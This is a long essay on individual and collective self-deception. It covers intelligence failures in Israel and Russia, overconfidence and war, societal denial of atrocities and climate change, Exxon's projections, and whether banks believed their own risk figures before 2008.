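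Israel partly mobilized its army in the spring of 1973, at great expense, and no war came. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had predicted this, which made his theory, the Concept, look stronger. That autumn, Israel's intelligence services knew that Arab armies were massing on two fronts, and King Hussein of Jordan warned the prime minister, Golda Meir, in person. In 1974 an official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed military intelligence for clinging to the Concept. Zeira had a reputation to defend and the government had a reason to avoid another costly mobilization, but the commission's findings can be explained without these motives.

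After the war, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against its prevailing assessments. Jervis notes that in the Iraq case, the unit's objections were heard but not accepted. The unit also did not prevent the surprise attack of October 7, 2023, when Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. According to the New York Times, Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier, but officers thought it was beyond the group's abilities. When an analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, a colonel dismissed her concern.

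The Israeli army published its own findings in February 2025, concluding that it had long believed Hamas wanted calm and was preparing, at most, for small raids. The following week, the domestic security service, Shin Bet, published a summary of its inquiry, which admitted its own failures but also blamed government policies that it said had helped Hamas grow stronger, including allowing money from Qatar to reach Gaza. The prime minister's office rejected this criticism. The army's inquiry did not examine political leaders' decisions, so it could not settle whether officials dismissed the plan because it threatened a policy they wanted to keep.

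Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 offers stronger evidence of a motive for self-deception. According to a study by the Royal United Services Institute in London, Russian planners expected to win within about ten days and kept the plan so secret that many of their commanders learned of it only shortly before the invasion. The Washington Post reported that the FSB, the Russian security service responsible for intelligence on Ukraine, had polls showing that many Ukrainians would resist, but told the Kremlin to expect a quick victory. Three days before the invasion, President Vladimir Putin humiliated his foreign intelligence chief on television for giving a hesitant answer about Ukraine.

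But American officials, who didn't want Kyiv to fall, also expected it to fall within days. So overestimating the Russian army and underestimating Ukraine's will to fight don't by themselves prove self-deception. The polls are better evidence, if the reporting is right, because they contradicted what Putin wanted to be true and the FSB already had them. If Putin never saw them, he was misinformed, though he had helped create a system in which few people would risk telling him.

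### When overconfidence pays

The political scientist Dominic Johnson argued in *Overconfidence and War* (2004) that people evolved a tendency to overestimate themselves because confidence helped them fight harder and bluff rivals into backing down. In his view, the same tendency leads the commanders of modern armies into disastrous wars.

The argument depends on how damaging a fight is. Suppose two men want something worth 10, and each loses 2 by fighting, whether or not he wins. Anyone with more than a 20 percent chance of winning gains on average by fighting. A man who fights only when he thinks he is stronger will give up too easily, so overestimating his strength can help him. If each loses 8 by fighting, a man needs more than an 80 percent chance of winning to gain on average. One who fights whenever he thinks he is stronger already fights too often, and overconfidence makes him fight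 more. A 2011 model by Johnson and James Fowler shows a similar pattern. It assumes that people consider who would win instead of weighing losses against gains, and someone who weighed them properly would not need to be overconfident.

In an experiment that Johnson and his colleagues published in 2006, people who played the leaders of rival countries tended to be overconfident, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. The players risked very little, though. Johnson's historical cases include the First World War and Vietnam, but also two crises that did not lead to immediate war, over Czechoslovakia in 1938 and Cuba in 1962. Including those crises makes his evidence better than if he had studied only wars, but historians judging a leader's confidence usually know what happened next, which may bias their judgment.

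The Vietnam War is a doubtful example of self-deception. Arendt found that officials made nearly all their decisions knowing that the policies would probably fail. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, wrote that it would be "idle" to expect the bombing to be decisive. Officials kept going because they feared admitting defeat, and that fear can prolong a war whatever anyone believes about winning it. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon set out another explanation, that both sides may sensibly expect to win because each keeps its real strength secret.

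Overconfidence may also lead to a good decision. Jervis notes that when Winston Churchill persuaded his colleagues to keep fighting Nazi Germany in June 1940, he used estimates of German strength that were even less accurate than those of Iraq's weapons.

### Policies chosen knowingly

The historian Shaul Mitelpunkt (2020), in *Self-deception, war, and the quest for the appropriate prophylactic*, objects that Galeotti's cases, the Bay of Pigs, Tonkin and Iraq, are all famous American failures. Treating them as lapses suggests that the rest of American foreign policy was sensible and honest. In 1953 the CIA helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister, and for more than twenty years American officials could think the plan had worked. The plan was morally dubious whether or not anyone had deceived himself about its chances of success.

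Mitelpunkt also asks what Kennedy should have learned from the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy could have concluded that he should question the CIA's briefings, or that the United States should not try to overthrow other governments. Mitelpunkt suggests that many Cubans had more to fear from a competent invasion than from the one that failed.

Galeotti replies that she is explaining particular decisions, not a whole foreign policy. She says that preventing self-deception would not "mend a poor ideology", but it might have prevented some tragic choices. She also defines self-deception by the evidence available at the time, so a policy can succeed by luck and still rest on a self-deceptive belief.

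Her reply works only if the belief made a difference to the decision, which is uncertain in the case of Iraq. In July 2002, eight months before the invasion, Blair wrote to Bush, "I will be with you, whatever." Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy US defense secretary, said in 2003 that officials had settled on the weapons as their main argument because it was the one everyone could agree on. Galeotti herself distinguishes the "selling reasons" for the war from the "real reasons". If Bush would have invaded even without believing that Iraq had the weapons, self-deception about them explains how he justified the war but doesn't explain why he chose it.

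Galeotti also argues that leaders are most likely to deceive themselves when they face momentous decisions under time pressure, which would make self-deception easier to predict and prevent than lying. Baderin (2020), in *From political self-deception to self-deception in political theory*, questions whether the evidence supports this contrast. The Bush administration fits the claim about time pressure poorly, because it had more than a year to prepare for war and set its own deadline. Galeotti answers that anything that makes leaders anxious about a wish can start self-deception, including a threat to their image. That is reasonable, but it covers so many situations that self-deception becomes hard to predict.

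Beliefs about what would follow the invasion may be a better candidate for self-deception than beliefs about the weapons. Jervis counts the agencies' warnings about the difficulty of rebuilding Iraq's political system among their successes, and Chilcot found that officials had identified the risk of internal conflict before the war. Three days before the invasion, Vice President Dick Cheney predicted that Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators. A government that wanted a short, cheap war had good evidence that it would not get one. Unlike the belief in the weapons, the belief in an easy occupation may have been necessary for the decision to invade.

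## How do whole societies avoid facing climate change and atrocities?

Historians can compare what a cabinet's intelligence agencies reported with its decision to go to war, because the cabinet leaves briefings and minutes. A public is only a loose community and has no such files, so the claim that a society was "in denial" is a claim about what its members knew and how that knowledge affected their behavior toward one another.

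In *States of Denial*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen (2001) traces his interest in denial to a winter night in Johannesburg in the 1950s, when he was twelve or thirteen. From his warm bedroom, he saw the old Zulu man who was guarding the house huddled over a charcoal fire. He felt that something was wrong, and then almost certainly fell asleep. Even after he came to understand apartheid, his awareness of it came and went without his choosing.

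### Three ways to deny an atrocity

Cohen sorts denials by what people are denying. In literal denial, they reject the fact itself. Successive Turkish governments, for example, have denied that there was any deliberate killing of Armenians between 1915 and 1917, when by Cohen's figures nearly one and a quarter million died in massacres and forced expulsions. In interpretive denial, people admit that something happened but call it something else, as when officials describe an expulsion as a "transfer of populations". In implicatory denial, people accept the fact and its usual name but avoid what it implies they should do. A viewer might know that a massacre took place in Rwanda but switch off the news because he can't bear to see the corpses.

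Cohen met all three in Israel, where he and Daphna Golan investigated the torture of Palestinian detainees for the human rights organization B'Tselem. Their critics replied that it didn't happen, that the organization was biased, that something happened but it wasn't torture, and that it was justified anyway. Liberals' reaction puzzled him more. They were concerned, but soon talked as if abuse were an unavoidable part of the conflict and they had heard enough about it. They had the information, since the press had covered B'Tselem's report widely and nearly everyone had served in the army or had a relative who had. In April 1995, interrogators shook a detainee named Abed al-Samad Harizat so violently that he died. Israel's High Court refused to forbid shaking, and the next day Cohen heard two bus passengers casually discussing what the lawyers meant by the Hebrew word for it. The court finally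 forbade shaking in 1999.

Only some of this could be self-deception. Cohen thinks most official denials are calculated lies, though a few are true. Implicatory denial need not involve any false belief, because someone can know about a massacre and do nothing. They deceive themselves only if they excuse their inaction with a claim they have good evidence against, such as that no donation ever reaches the victims.

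States and bystanders both take part in denial. A state can hide records, supply euphemisms and punish people who talk, which Cohen calls official denial. In what he calls cultural denial, people reach unwritten agreements about what they will mention in public without anyone telling them to. Each kind makes the other easier, because people who would rather not know have little reason to question a euphemism, and officials can get away with a flimsy story if few people want to test it.

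### The neighbors of Mauthausen

The Nazis opened the Mauthausen concentration camp above a small Austrian town in 1938, and at least 90,000 people died there and in its subcamps. Forty years after the war, the historian Gordon Horwitz interviewed people who had lived nearby. According to Cohen, many said they had seen smoke from the furnaces and heard rumors about the camp, but had not really known what was going on. They had asked few questions and couldn't "put together" what they did know.

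Documents from the time show that some of them knew a great deal. In September 1941, a farmer named Eleonore Gusenbauer complained to the authorities that guards were shooting prisoners in the camp's quarry, in view of her property, and that the wounded lay beside the dead for hours. She asked them to stop these inhuman acts or commit them where nobody could see. She described the killings plainly, but if the guards had granted her second request, she could have gone back to not thinking about them.

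At Hartheim Castle, not far from the Mauthausen concentration camp, the Nazis gassed disabled people and burned their bodies. The villagers noticed the smoke and the smell. Christian Wirth, one of the officials in charge, blamed waste oil and threatened to send anyone who spread other rumors to a concentration camp. Fear clearly helped keep people near such places quiet, but it can't explain everything they did. In February 1945, several hundred Soviet prisoners broke out of Mauthausen, and many local people joined the SS in hunting them down. A few families hid escaped prisoners until the war ended. Both groups must have had little doubt about what the camp was.

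People who lived far from any camp also heard about the murder of the Jews. Friedrich Kellner, a court official in a small town in Hesse, wrote in his diary in October 1941 that a soldier on leave had described seeing Ukrainians shoot naked Jewish men and women at the edge of a ditch, on SS orders. The historian Eric Johnson and the sociologist Karl-Heinz Reuband later surveyed about 3,000 older Germans and concluded that perhaps a third of the population had known of the mass murder before the war ended. Most respondents were recalling events from half a century earlier. They had reason to play down what they had known, though some may have mixed it up with what they learned after 1945.

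"We didn't know" was probably true of many Germans and a lie from many others. In between were people who had heard something and chose not to find out more. They were willfully ignorant, like the person Richard Holton imagines who avoids upsetting data. A villager at Hartheim went further if he smelled the smoke, heard the rumors and still persuaded himself that the staff were burning oil. But many of his neighbors may have repeated that story without believing it, because it was safe to repeat.

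### Learning what not to notice

In *The Elephant in the Room*, the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel (2006) studies silences in which everyone knows something and nobody mentions it. He separates noticing something from acknowledging it, and argues that people learn rules for both. For example, judges instruct jurors to disregard evidence that the police obtained illegally, and a girl who never hears anyone mention her father's drinking learns without being told that she isn't supposed to notice it. The rules range from strict taboos to matters of tact, such as pretending not to see that a man's fly is open.

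Conversation has rules too, and it takes at least two people to keep a silence, one who doesn't tell and one who doesn't ask. Zerubavel describes Holocaust survivors who never spoke about what had happened to them and children who never asked. One daughter could not say whether she or her mother had stopped the conversation about how her grandmother was killed. People also avoid talking about the silence itself, which makes it hard to challenge. Governments can impose silence by force. During the "Dirty War" of the late 1970s and early 1980s, Argentina's military rulers kidnapped their opponents and then forbade any discussion of the disappearances.

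Zerubavel's account helps explain how silence can be collective even though each belief belongs to an individual. No villager alone could have kept Mauthausen out of conversation, and a newcomer would have learned not to mention it much as the girl did.

His favorite illustration, "The Emperor's New Clothes", conflates two situations, though. In the story, each onlooker thinks the others can see the cloth, which is pluralistic ignorance, so when somebody says the emperor is naked, they all learn something. In the drinker's family, everyone may already know that the others know. A child who spoke up would tell them nothing new and would only force them to respond. Giving people information might therefore end the first kind of silence but not the second.

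Zerubavel takes his examples from films, novels, politics and family life, and deliberately avoids studying any single case in depth. His examples show that the pattern turns up in many places, but not how common it is. He also admits that it's hard to tell whether people are avoiding a subject or just talking about something else.

### A winter without snow

For *Living in denial*, the sociologist Kari Norgaard lived in a rural Norwegian community that she calls Bygdaby during the unusually warm winter of 2000–2001. The first snow came two months late, people could not fish through the ice, and the ski resort had to pay for artificial snow. She interviewed residents, observed their daily lives, and watched what happened when climate change came up.

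In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, Norgaard found that people knew about global warming and worried about it. A resident named Vigdis said she was afraid of a future with no difference between winter and summer, but only when she sat down and thought about it. A high school student said that "you have the knowledge, but you live in a completely different world." Norgaard calls this a double reality, adapting a phrase that the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used for people who know that a nuclear war could kill them at any moment but carry on as usual. Kjersti, a teacher, called thinking in parallel a skill.

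People in Bygdaby avoided facing climate change partly by learning from one another what to pay attention to, which feelings to show and what to talk about, and by spending their days on local problems they could manage. A review for the Society of Environmental Journalists lists some of the ways they kept their composure, which included being stoical about messy feelings, recycling diligently, attending to shopping and bills, and saying they weren't as bad as the Americans. In *People want to protect themselves a little bit*, Norgaard argues that thinking about the climate made residents feel helpless, guilty and insecure, and threatened their sense of who they were. Norway was one of the world's largest oil exporters, so residents were benefiting from the oil that was helping to melt their snow.

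Norgaard argued against the common idea that the public does nothing because it lacks information or doesn't care. But if residents accepted that the climate was changing, it isn't obvious what they were deceiving themselves about. Harding (2015), in *Living in Denial*, notes that residents had no interest in deceiving others but many motives to deceive themselves, and that they talked about the effects on skiing and fishing while avoiding the cause. Most of this is implicatory denial. The best candidate for a false belief is their sense that everyday life would go on much as before, which they could keep only by not connecting it with what they knew.

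There are also more ordinary explanations for the silence. The excuse that one person can't do anything about the climate is close to the truth in a town of 14,000 people. Nobody can worry about everything, and a single warm winter is weak evidence of a trend. Norgaard studied one community and had no comparison town where the snow came on time, so she couldn't measure how much of the silence came from anxiety. The feelings residents described to her are the best evidence that at least some of it did.

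### What people think of their neighbors

If people rarely discuss the climate, they can easily misjudge how much others care. In 2021 and 2022, Gallup World Poll interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many of their fellow citizens they thought would do so.

| | Share |
|---|---|
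| Would give 1 percent of their income | 69% |
| Average guess at how many others would | 43% |
| Think people in their country should try to fight global warming | 86% |
| Want their government to do more | 89% |

In every country, the average guess was lower than the share of people who said yes. Saying yes to an interviewer doesn't commit anyone to paying, so the 69 percent may be too high, and the guesses might be closer to the share who would actually pay. But the answers do reflect some real willingness to pay, since in an American sample, people who said yes gave 43 percent more to a climate charity than people who said no.

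Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, looked for the same mistake in how people judge others' opinions. They asked 3,653 people in 11 countries to estimate how many of their fellow citizens thought human activity was mainly or partly responsible for climate change. In every country, people on average underestimated this share, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. They also overestimated how many people thought the climate was not changing at all.

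Some of this underestimation may come from how people guess. On any subject, they tend to overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones. Geiger and colleagues asked participants to divide 100 percent among five opinions. Someone with no idea might put 20 on each and so estimate that 40 percent of the public believes climate change has a human cause, when the true figures ranged from 71 to 88. Guessing explains the poll less completely, because people who were simply drawn toward the middle of the scale should have given an average between 50 and 69 percent, not 43.

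### Three explanations for doing nothing

Pluralistic ignorance could hold back action as well as talk. Suppose that 69 people in a village of 100 would help pay for a flood wall if they expected at least half the village to pay. If they all think that only 43 would, nobody pays. Each then sees that nobody else is paying, which seems to confirm his low opinion of his neighbors, although most of them would pay if they expected enough others to. The villagers, like the managers who confirmed the deadline, need not be deceiving themselves.

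But the village might also fail without any misunderstanding. Suppose every $100 a household pays prevents $5 of flood damage to each of 100 households. If everyone pays, each household is $400 better off. But each household's own $100 saves it only $5, so a household that cares only about its own costs won't pay, however well it knows its neighbors. Economists call this a collective-action problem. The usual solution is a rule that makes everyone pay, which is consistent with the finding that 89 percent want their governments to do more.

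These explanations predict different results when someone corrects the misperception. If pluralistic ignorance is the main obstacle, people should do more once they learn how many others agree with them. If they are free riding or avoiding an upsetting subject, learning this should make little difference.

Geiger and colleagues tested this by reminding all their participants of their own estimates and telling half of them the real figure for their country. Among people who believed in a human cause, those who learned the figure were very slightly more willing to voice their opinion to strangers, but the difference was small enough to be chance. They were no more willing to change how they lived, and no more likely to want their government to make the climate a priority. At least some believers did take in the message. In a follow-up in Brazil, those who saw it put the share of fellow believers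 at 73 percent on average, compared with 64 percent among those who didn't and a true figure of 88 percent.

This is good evidence that a single message about other people's opinions changes little, but it doesn't rule out pluralistic ignorance. Geiger and colleagues corrected beliefs about opinions, whereas the villagers need to know whether their neighbors will pay, not whether they believe in floods. In the poll, people were 0.46 percentage points more likely to be willing to give for each point higher they guessed the share of others who would give. If the guesses caused the willingness, correcting the whole 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points. But people who would give may assume that others are like them, in which case changing their guesses would do nothing.

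Geiger and colleagues also cite American experiments in which people supported climate policies more after hearing that most Americans agreed with them. But many earlier experiments on environmental messages used invented figures, which can exaggerate the effect by overstating how many people agree.

Literal denial, at least, is now too rare to explain much. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* found that belief in climate change averaged 85.7 percent across 63 countries, and support for climate policies 72.2 percent. A collective-action problem is probably the main reason people who accept the facts don't make large sacrifices on their own. But it doesn't explain why people in Bygdaby avoided the subject, since talking takes little effort and voters who want a binding rule have good reason to demand one. Norgaard's account of guilt and helplessness explains the silence better,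 and the silence keeps people from learning that their neighbors would support a rule.

### What Exxon knew

Some people have also worked to keep the public in doubt about climate change. In 2023, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the global warming projections that scientists at the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, made between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed, and found that 63 to 83 percent were accurate. The projections averaged 0.2°C of warming per decade and were as skillful as those of independent researchers. Yet a 1988 internal memo proposed that Exxon emphasize the uncertainty of the science. In 1997, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier.

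ExxonMobil denies misleading the public and points out that its scientists published their research. Its accurate projections show what evidence the company had but don't show what Raymond believed, so he may have deceived himself. The assumptions a company uses in its own plans are a better guide to its beliefs, as with the tobacco directors who set money aside for lawsuits. In the mid-1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times, engineers designing a gas project off Nova Scotia allowed for half a meter of sea-level rise from global warming. The owners included an Exxon subsidiary and Mobil, which merged with Exxon in 1999. This is only one project, and the allowance may have been a cheap precaution, but it is hard to reconcile with telling the public that the science was too uncertain to act on.

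A newspaper reader who doubted global warming in 1997 because oil companies told him to was deceived by others, not by himself. Bygdaby is a useful comparison because its residents avoided the subject even though, as Skeptical Science's *Living in Denial in Norway* points out, they were relatively isolated from the oil companies' campaigns in the United States.

Corporate deception and self-deception can also work together. A commuter who didn't want to give up his car might have believed one oil advertisement and dismissed a dozen reports from scientists. The company would have deceived him, but he would have helped by reading the advertisement less critically than the reports. An advertiser who knows that people want reassurance therefore doesn't need a very convincing argument.

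## Did banks believe their own risk figures before 2008?

The allowance that engineers made for rising seas off Nova Scotia is a clue to what an oil company believed, because it cost money. There are many more clues of this kind about banks before the 2008 financial crisis. They lent against American houses and kept much of the risk, and their staff bought houses of their own.

House prices in twenty American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 percent by 2011. Borrowers defaulted, and securities that rating agencies had called almost risk-free lost much of their value. Bear Stearns, an investment bank, had to sell itself to JPMorgan in March 2008, and its rival Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September.

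### How a nearly safe security fails

In securitization, a bank pools mortgages and sells investors claims on the repayments, divided into slices. The bottom slice takes the first losses, and the top slice loses nothing until the slices below it are gone. Suppose, for simplicity, that a pool contains 100 equal mortgages, that borrowers who default repay nothing, and that the top slice is safe unless more than 20 default. If each borrower has a 10 percent chance of defaulting, independently of the others, the chance of more than 20 defaults is about 1 in 1,200.

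But borrowers live in the same economy, so their defaults are linked. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a housing slump in which 28 percent of them default, and that otherwise 8 percent do. The average risk is still 10 percent, and the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults is only 0.04, on a scale where 1 means they always default together. Yet the top slice now has about a 9.5 percent chance of losing money.

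Banks also pooled the slices in securities called collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A middle slice might start to lose money after 15 defaults and be worthless after 20. A bank could combine 100 such slices from different mortgage pools and make the top of the new pool safe unless more than 20 of the slices lost money.

| | Defaults independent | Defaults correlated at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
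| Chance that the mortgage pool's top slice loses money | 0.08% | 9.5% |
| Chance that the CDO's top slice loses money | Less than one in a billion | 10% |
| Typical loss on the mortgage pool's top slice in a slump | No slump | About a tenth of its value |
| Typical loss on the CDO's top slice in a slump | No slump | Nearly all of its value |

In a slump almost all the middle slices fail at once, so pooling them gives no protection. The real securities behaved much the same way. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated in 2018 that top-rated mortgage securities had lost 2.3 percent on average by 2013, while top-rated CDO slices lost far more.

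Real models assumed some correlation between defaults, but too little. They relied on data from years of rising house prices, when a borrower who couldn't pay could usually sell the house, so defaults rarely happened together. An analyst could make this mistake without wanting any particular answer.

### The inside job and the bubble

There are two main explanations of why so many bankers relied on such estimates. One is that bankers had bad incentives, so they collected their fees and passed the risk on even though they knew the loans were poor. Credit Slips' *Why Housing?* (2012) summarizes a version of this argument, in which private securitization let intermediaries exploit investors' lack of information for short-term gain. The other is that bankers mistakenly believed house prices would keep rising, which would have made even careless loans fairly safe.

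*Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen 2012) defends the second explanation. Of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010, 84 percent were making the same payment when they first defaulted as when they took out the loan, which counts against the "inside job" story that brokers trapped borrowers in loans whose payments later jumped. Banks had also kept so much of the risk that their own losses nearly brought down the financial system. Some of the biggest winners, such as the hedge fund managers John Paulson and Michael Burry, had little or no earlier experience with mortgages.

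Forecasts from the time support part of this argument. In August 2005, Lehman's analysts published estimates of how much a pool of subprime mortgages, loans to people with poor credit, would lose under different assumptions about house prices:

| House prices | Probability | Share of the pool lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Slow to 5% a year | 50% | 5.6% |
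| Stay flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

The analysts called the last case a "meltdown", though it assumed that prices would fall by only 14 percent. They saw that falling prices would be disastrous for these loans, but underestimated how likely a fall was. Analysts who wanted to hide the danger would hardly have published this table. The forecast may still have been motivated, since Lehman made money from mortgages, but the table can't show whether wishful thinking or recent price history made 5 percent seem reasonable.

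### What the bankers bought for themselves

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, used property records to study bankers' private beliefs. A bonus might reward a banker for selling a bad security but not for overpaying for his own house, so his home purchases could indicate what he believed. They took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a securitization conference in early 2006 and compared them with 400 equity analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't specialize in real estate.

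If the managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold homes or at least avoided buying more. They did neither. These are the numbers of second homes and moves to a more expensive home per 100 homeowners:

| | Securitization managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

After adjusting for age and for how many people already owned several homes, only the gap with the analysts in 2005 was statistically significant. The evidence that the managers weren't cautious is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were reckless. The gap was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than around New York. Managers at firms that sold the securities also did worse in their own property dealings than managers at firms that bought them, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if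 the sellers had known better.

Cheng and colleagues' study of managers' own homes is weaker evidence against moral hazard, the temptation to take risks at other people's expense, than Marginal Revolution's *Further evidence that the housing crisis was about screwy beliefs* (2014) suggests. The managers' homes were not subprime, so a trader could have thought that the loans he was packaging were bad and that his beach condominium was a good investment. Lawsuits have uncovered emails in which people who worked on CDOs called such securities garbage. Cheng and colleagues also couldn't see whether managers had bet against housing in some other way, though this was difficult and expensive to do.

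Sincere belief isn't enough for self-deception either, because the managers may have had no good reason to expect a crash. But managers who worked with mortgages every day did worse with their own homes than analysts at similar firms who didn't work with mortgages. If everyone had made the same mistake, the better-informed group should have done at least as well. The managers' incomes had risen with the boom, so they may have wanted to believe it would last. In a preliminary draft from 2012, Cheng, Raina and Xiong found that real estate lawyers, who also knew the market, did better than the managers. This comparison would strengthen the case for a motive, but it does not appear in the published article.

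Bad incentives and bad beliefs can therefore both be true explanations. If a bonus makes a banker more willing to sell a security he knows is bad, only the incentive explanation applies. If it makes him less able to see that the security is bad, both apply, and he is deceiving himself. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't show why the managers were unaware.

### What the chief executives lost

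In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2010), Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied the chief executives of 95 banks. In 2006 the median chief executive's shares and options in his bank were worth more than eight times his pay for that year. By the end of 2008, chief executives had lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, with a median loss of $5.1 million. Few had sold much beforehand, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no case of hedging in the insider trading records. Banks whose chief executives had more money at stake did worse, if anything. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that these executives took risks they thought would benefit shareholders.

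Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, reply that final losses are only part of the story. Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, lost $931 million on paper, measured from the share price's peak. But since 2000 he had also received about $461 million from selling shares and $62 million in cash bonuses. The top five executives at each firm did as follows:

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
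|---|---|---|
| Value of their holdings in 2000 | About $800 million | About $600 million |
| Cash from bonuses and share sales, 2000–2008 | About $1.4 billion | About $1 billion |

Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse, since executives who had foreseen it would have sold all their shares. But they argue that someone can lose a fortune on a gamble that was worth taking. Suppose a risky strategy pays an executive $20 million in cash each year, with a 10 percent chance each year that the bank will collapse and wipe out his $100 million in shares. On average he gains $10 million a year. If the bank collapses in the fourth year, he will have lost more than he took out, even though he understood the odds perfectly.

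So the losses show that chief executives did not expect disaster soon, but they don't show that the executives thought it impossible. Bhagat and Bolton (2011), in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, examined the 14 largest American financial firms and favored the incentives explanation. But chief executives' pay can't show what their banks believed, because many chief executives knew little about the positions that ruined their banks.

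### Inside the banks

The Swiss bank UBS lost $18.7 billion on American mortgages in 2007. In a report to shareholders the following April, it explained how its risk measures had missed the danger. One of its trading desks built CDOs and kept many of the top slices. It often bought insurance against only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses, because past price movements suggested losses would never be larger. UBS's risk system counted these slices as fully hedged, so they used up none of the desk's risk limits.

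The desk also had a reason to keep the slices. UBS lent its traders money cheaply and didn't separate profits due to skill from profits due to cheap funding. A trader who held $10 billion of slices that paid 0.2 percentage points more than UBS charged him would earn the bank $20 million a year, apparently without risk. UBS's risk controllers relied on the top credit ratings and did not examine the underlying mortgages.

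UBS is a good example of a failure of the organization as a whole. A risk controller who read the limit reports had reason to think the desk was safe, and a trader may have trusted the ratings. But the bank as a whole had information showing that it had insured only a few percent of these positions. If the traders resisted a closer look because of their bonuses, this would be self-deception like that of the safety board whose voting rule hid its members' objections. UBS's account shows that the traders had a motive and that the bank overlooked the risk, but not that the motive caused the oversight.

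The UBS case also weakens the argument that banks can't have had bad incentives, given how much risk they kept. The bank stood to lose billions, but the traders who kept the slices had already been collecting bonuses on them.

The evidence from other firms is more varied. In 2011 the Democratic majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions". The Republican members disputed much of the majority's account. But some of the commission's evidence is hard to explain as ignorance. Clayton Holdings, which checked loans for banks, found that 28 percent of the loans it examined between January 2006 and June 2007 failed to meet the lenders' standards. The banks accepted 39 percent of these anyway. A bank that knew this and did not tell investors was misleading them, whatever it thought about house prices.

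In 2006, Richard Bowen, a senior underwriter at Citigroup, found that about 60 percent of certain mortgages the bank was buying were defective. He warned his superiors for more than a year. Citigroup also held about $43 billion of top CDO slices. Its chief executive, Charles Prince, said he learned about them only in September 2007. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that it wouldn't have helped him to hear earlier that there was a "one in a billion" chance of $40 billion going bad. A CDO model that ignores correlation gives roughly that probability. Prince was not deceiving himself about slices he had never heard of, but Citigroup kept buying the mortgages after Bowen reported his findings.

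The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on CDOs. In August 2007, Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit responsible, told investors that he could not see a realistic scenario in which AIG would lose even one dollar on these contracts. Thirteen months later, the government had to rescue AIG. Joseph St. Denis, an AIG accountant, later told Congress that Cassano had kept him out of valuing the contracts for fear that he would "pollute the process". If St. Denis's account is accurate, Cassano was choosing who could look at the evidence, which fits both self-deception and an attempt to hide losses.

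### Lehman's limits

Anton Valukas, a lawyer appointed by the bankruptcy court to examine Lehman's failure, reported in 2010 that its managers had raised the firm's limit on total risk from $2.3 billion in 2006 to $4 billion by early 2008. They ran regular stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe market shock, but left out some of the firm's riskiest holdings, including much of its commercial property and private equity. Lehman's chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, had lost influence over these decisions, and the firm moved her to another job in 2007.

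Lehman's managers wanted to expand while competitors were retreating and may have knowingly accepted the extra risk, so raising a limit isn't self-deception in itself. The stress tests are better evidence, because leaving out the most dangerous holdings produces a comforting number that people may then believe. Bebchuk and colleagues report that the board's pay committee, in awarding bonuses for 2007, praised executives for "maintaining the Firm's strong risk controls". Any committee members who didn't know about the omissions were misinformed, while any executives who knew and still took comfort from the results were deceiving themselves.

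Lehman also deceived others. At the end of several quarters, it used an accounting device known as Repo 105 to make its debts look smaller, by about $50 billion in the spring of 2008, without telling investors. Valukas thought there were grounds to sue over this, but not over the risk limits, which he considered a matter of business judgment.

Goldman Sachs read the same market differently. After several days of mortgage losses in December 2006, its managers met and decided to reduce the bank's exposure to mortgages. Goldman then kept selling mortgage securities to clients while betting against some of those securities, and in 2010 it paid $550 million to settle a fraud case over one CDO. Avoiding self-deception therefore did not stop the bank from treating its customers badly.

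### Rajan's warning

In August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, spoke at a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that honored Alan Greenspan, the retiring head of the Federal Reserve. Rajan had expected to show that modern finance had made banks safer, but his figures suggested otherwise. He argued that bankers' pay encouraged them to take risks that bring steady profits for years and then, rarely, enormous losses. Bankers who avoided these risks would look worse than their competitors until the losses came.

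Most audience members who commented disagreed with Rajan, who later wrote that he had felt like an early Christian among half-starved lions. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the basic premise "largely misguided" and compared modern finance to modern transport, which has occasional terrible crashes but is safer overall. The economist Alan Blinder defended Rajan against what he saw as unremitting attack.

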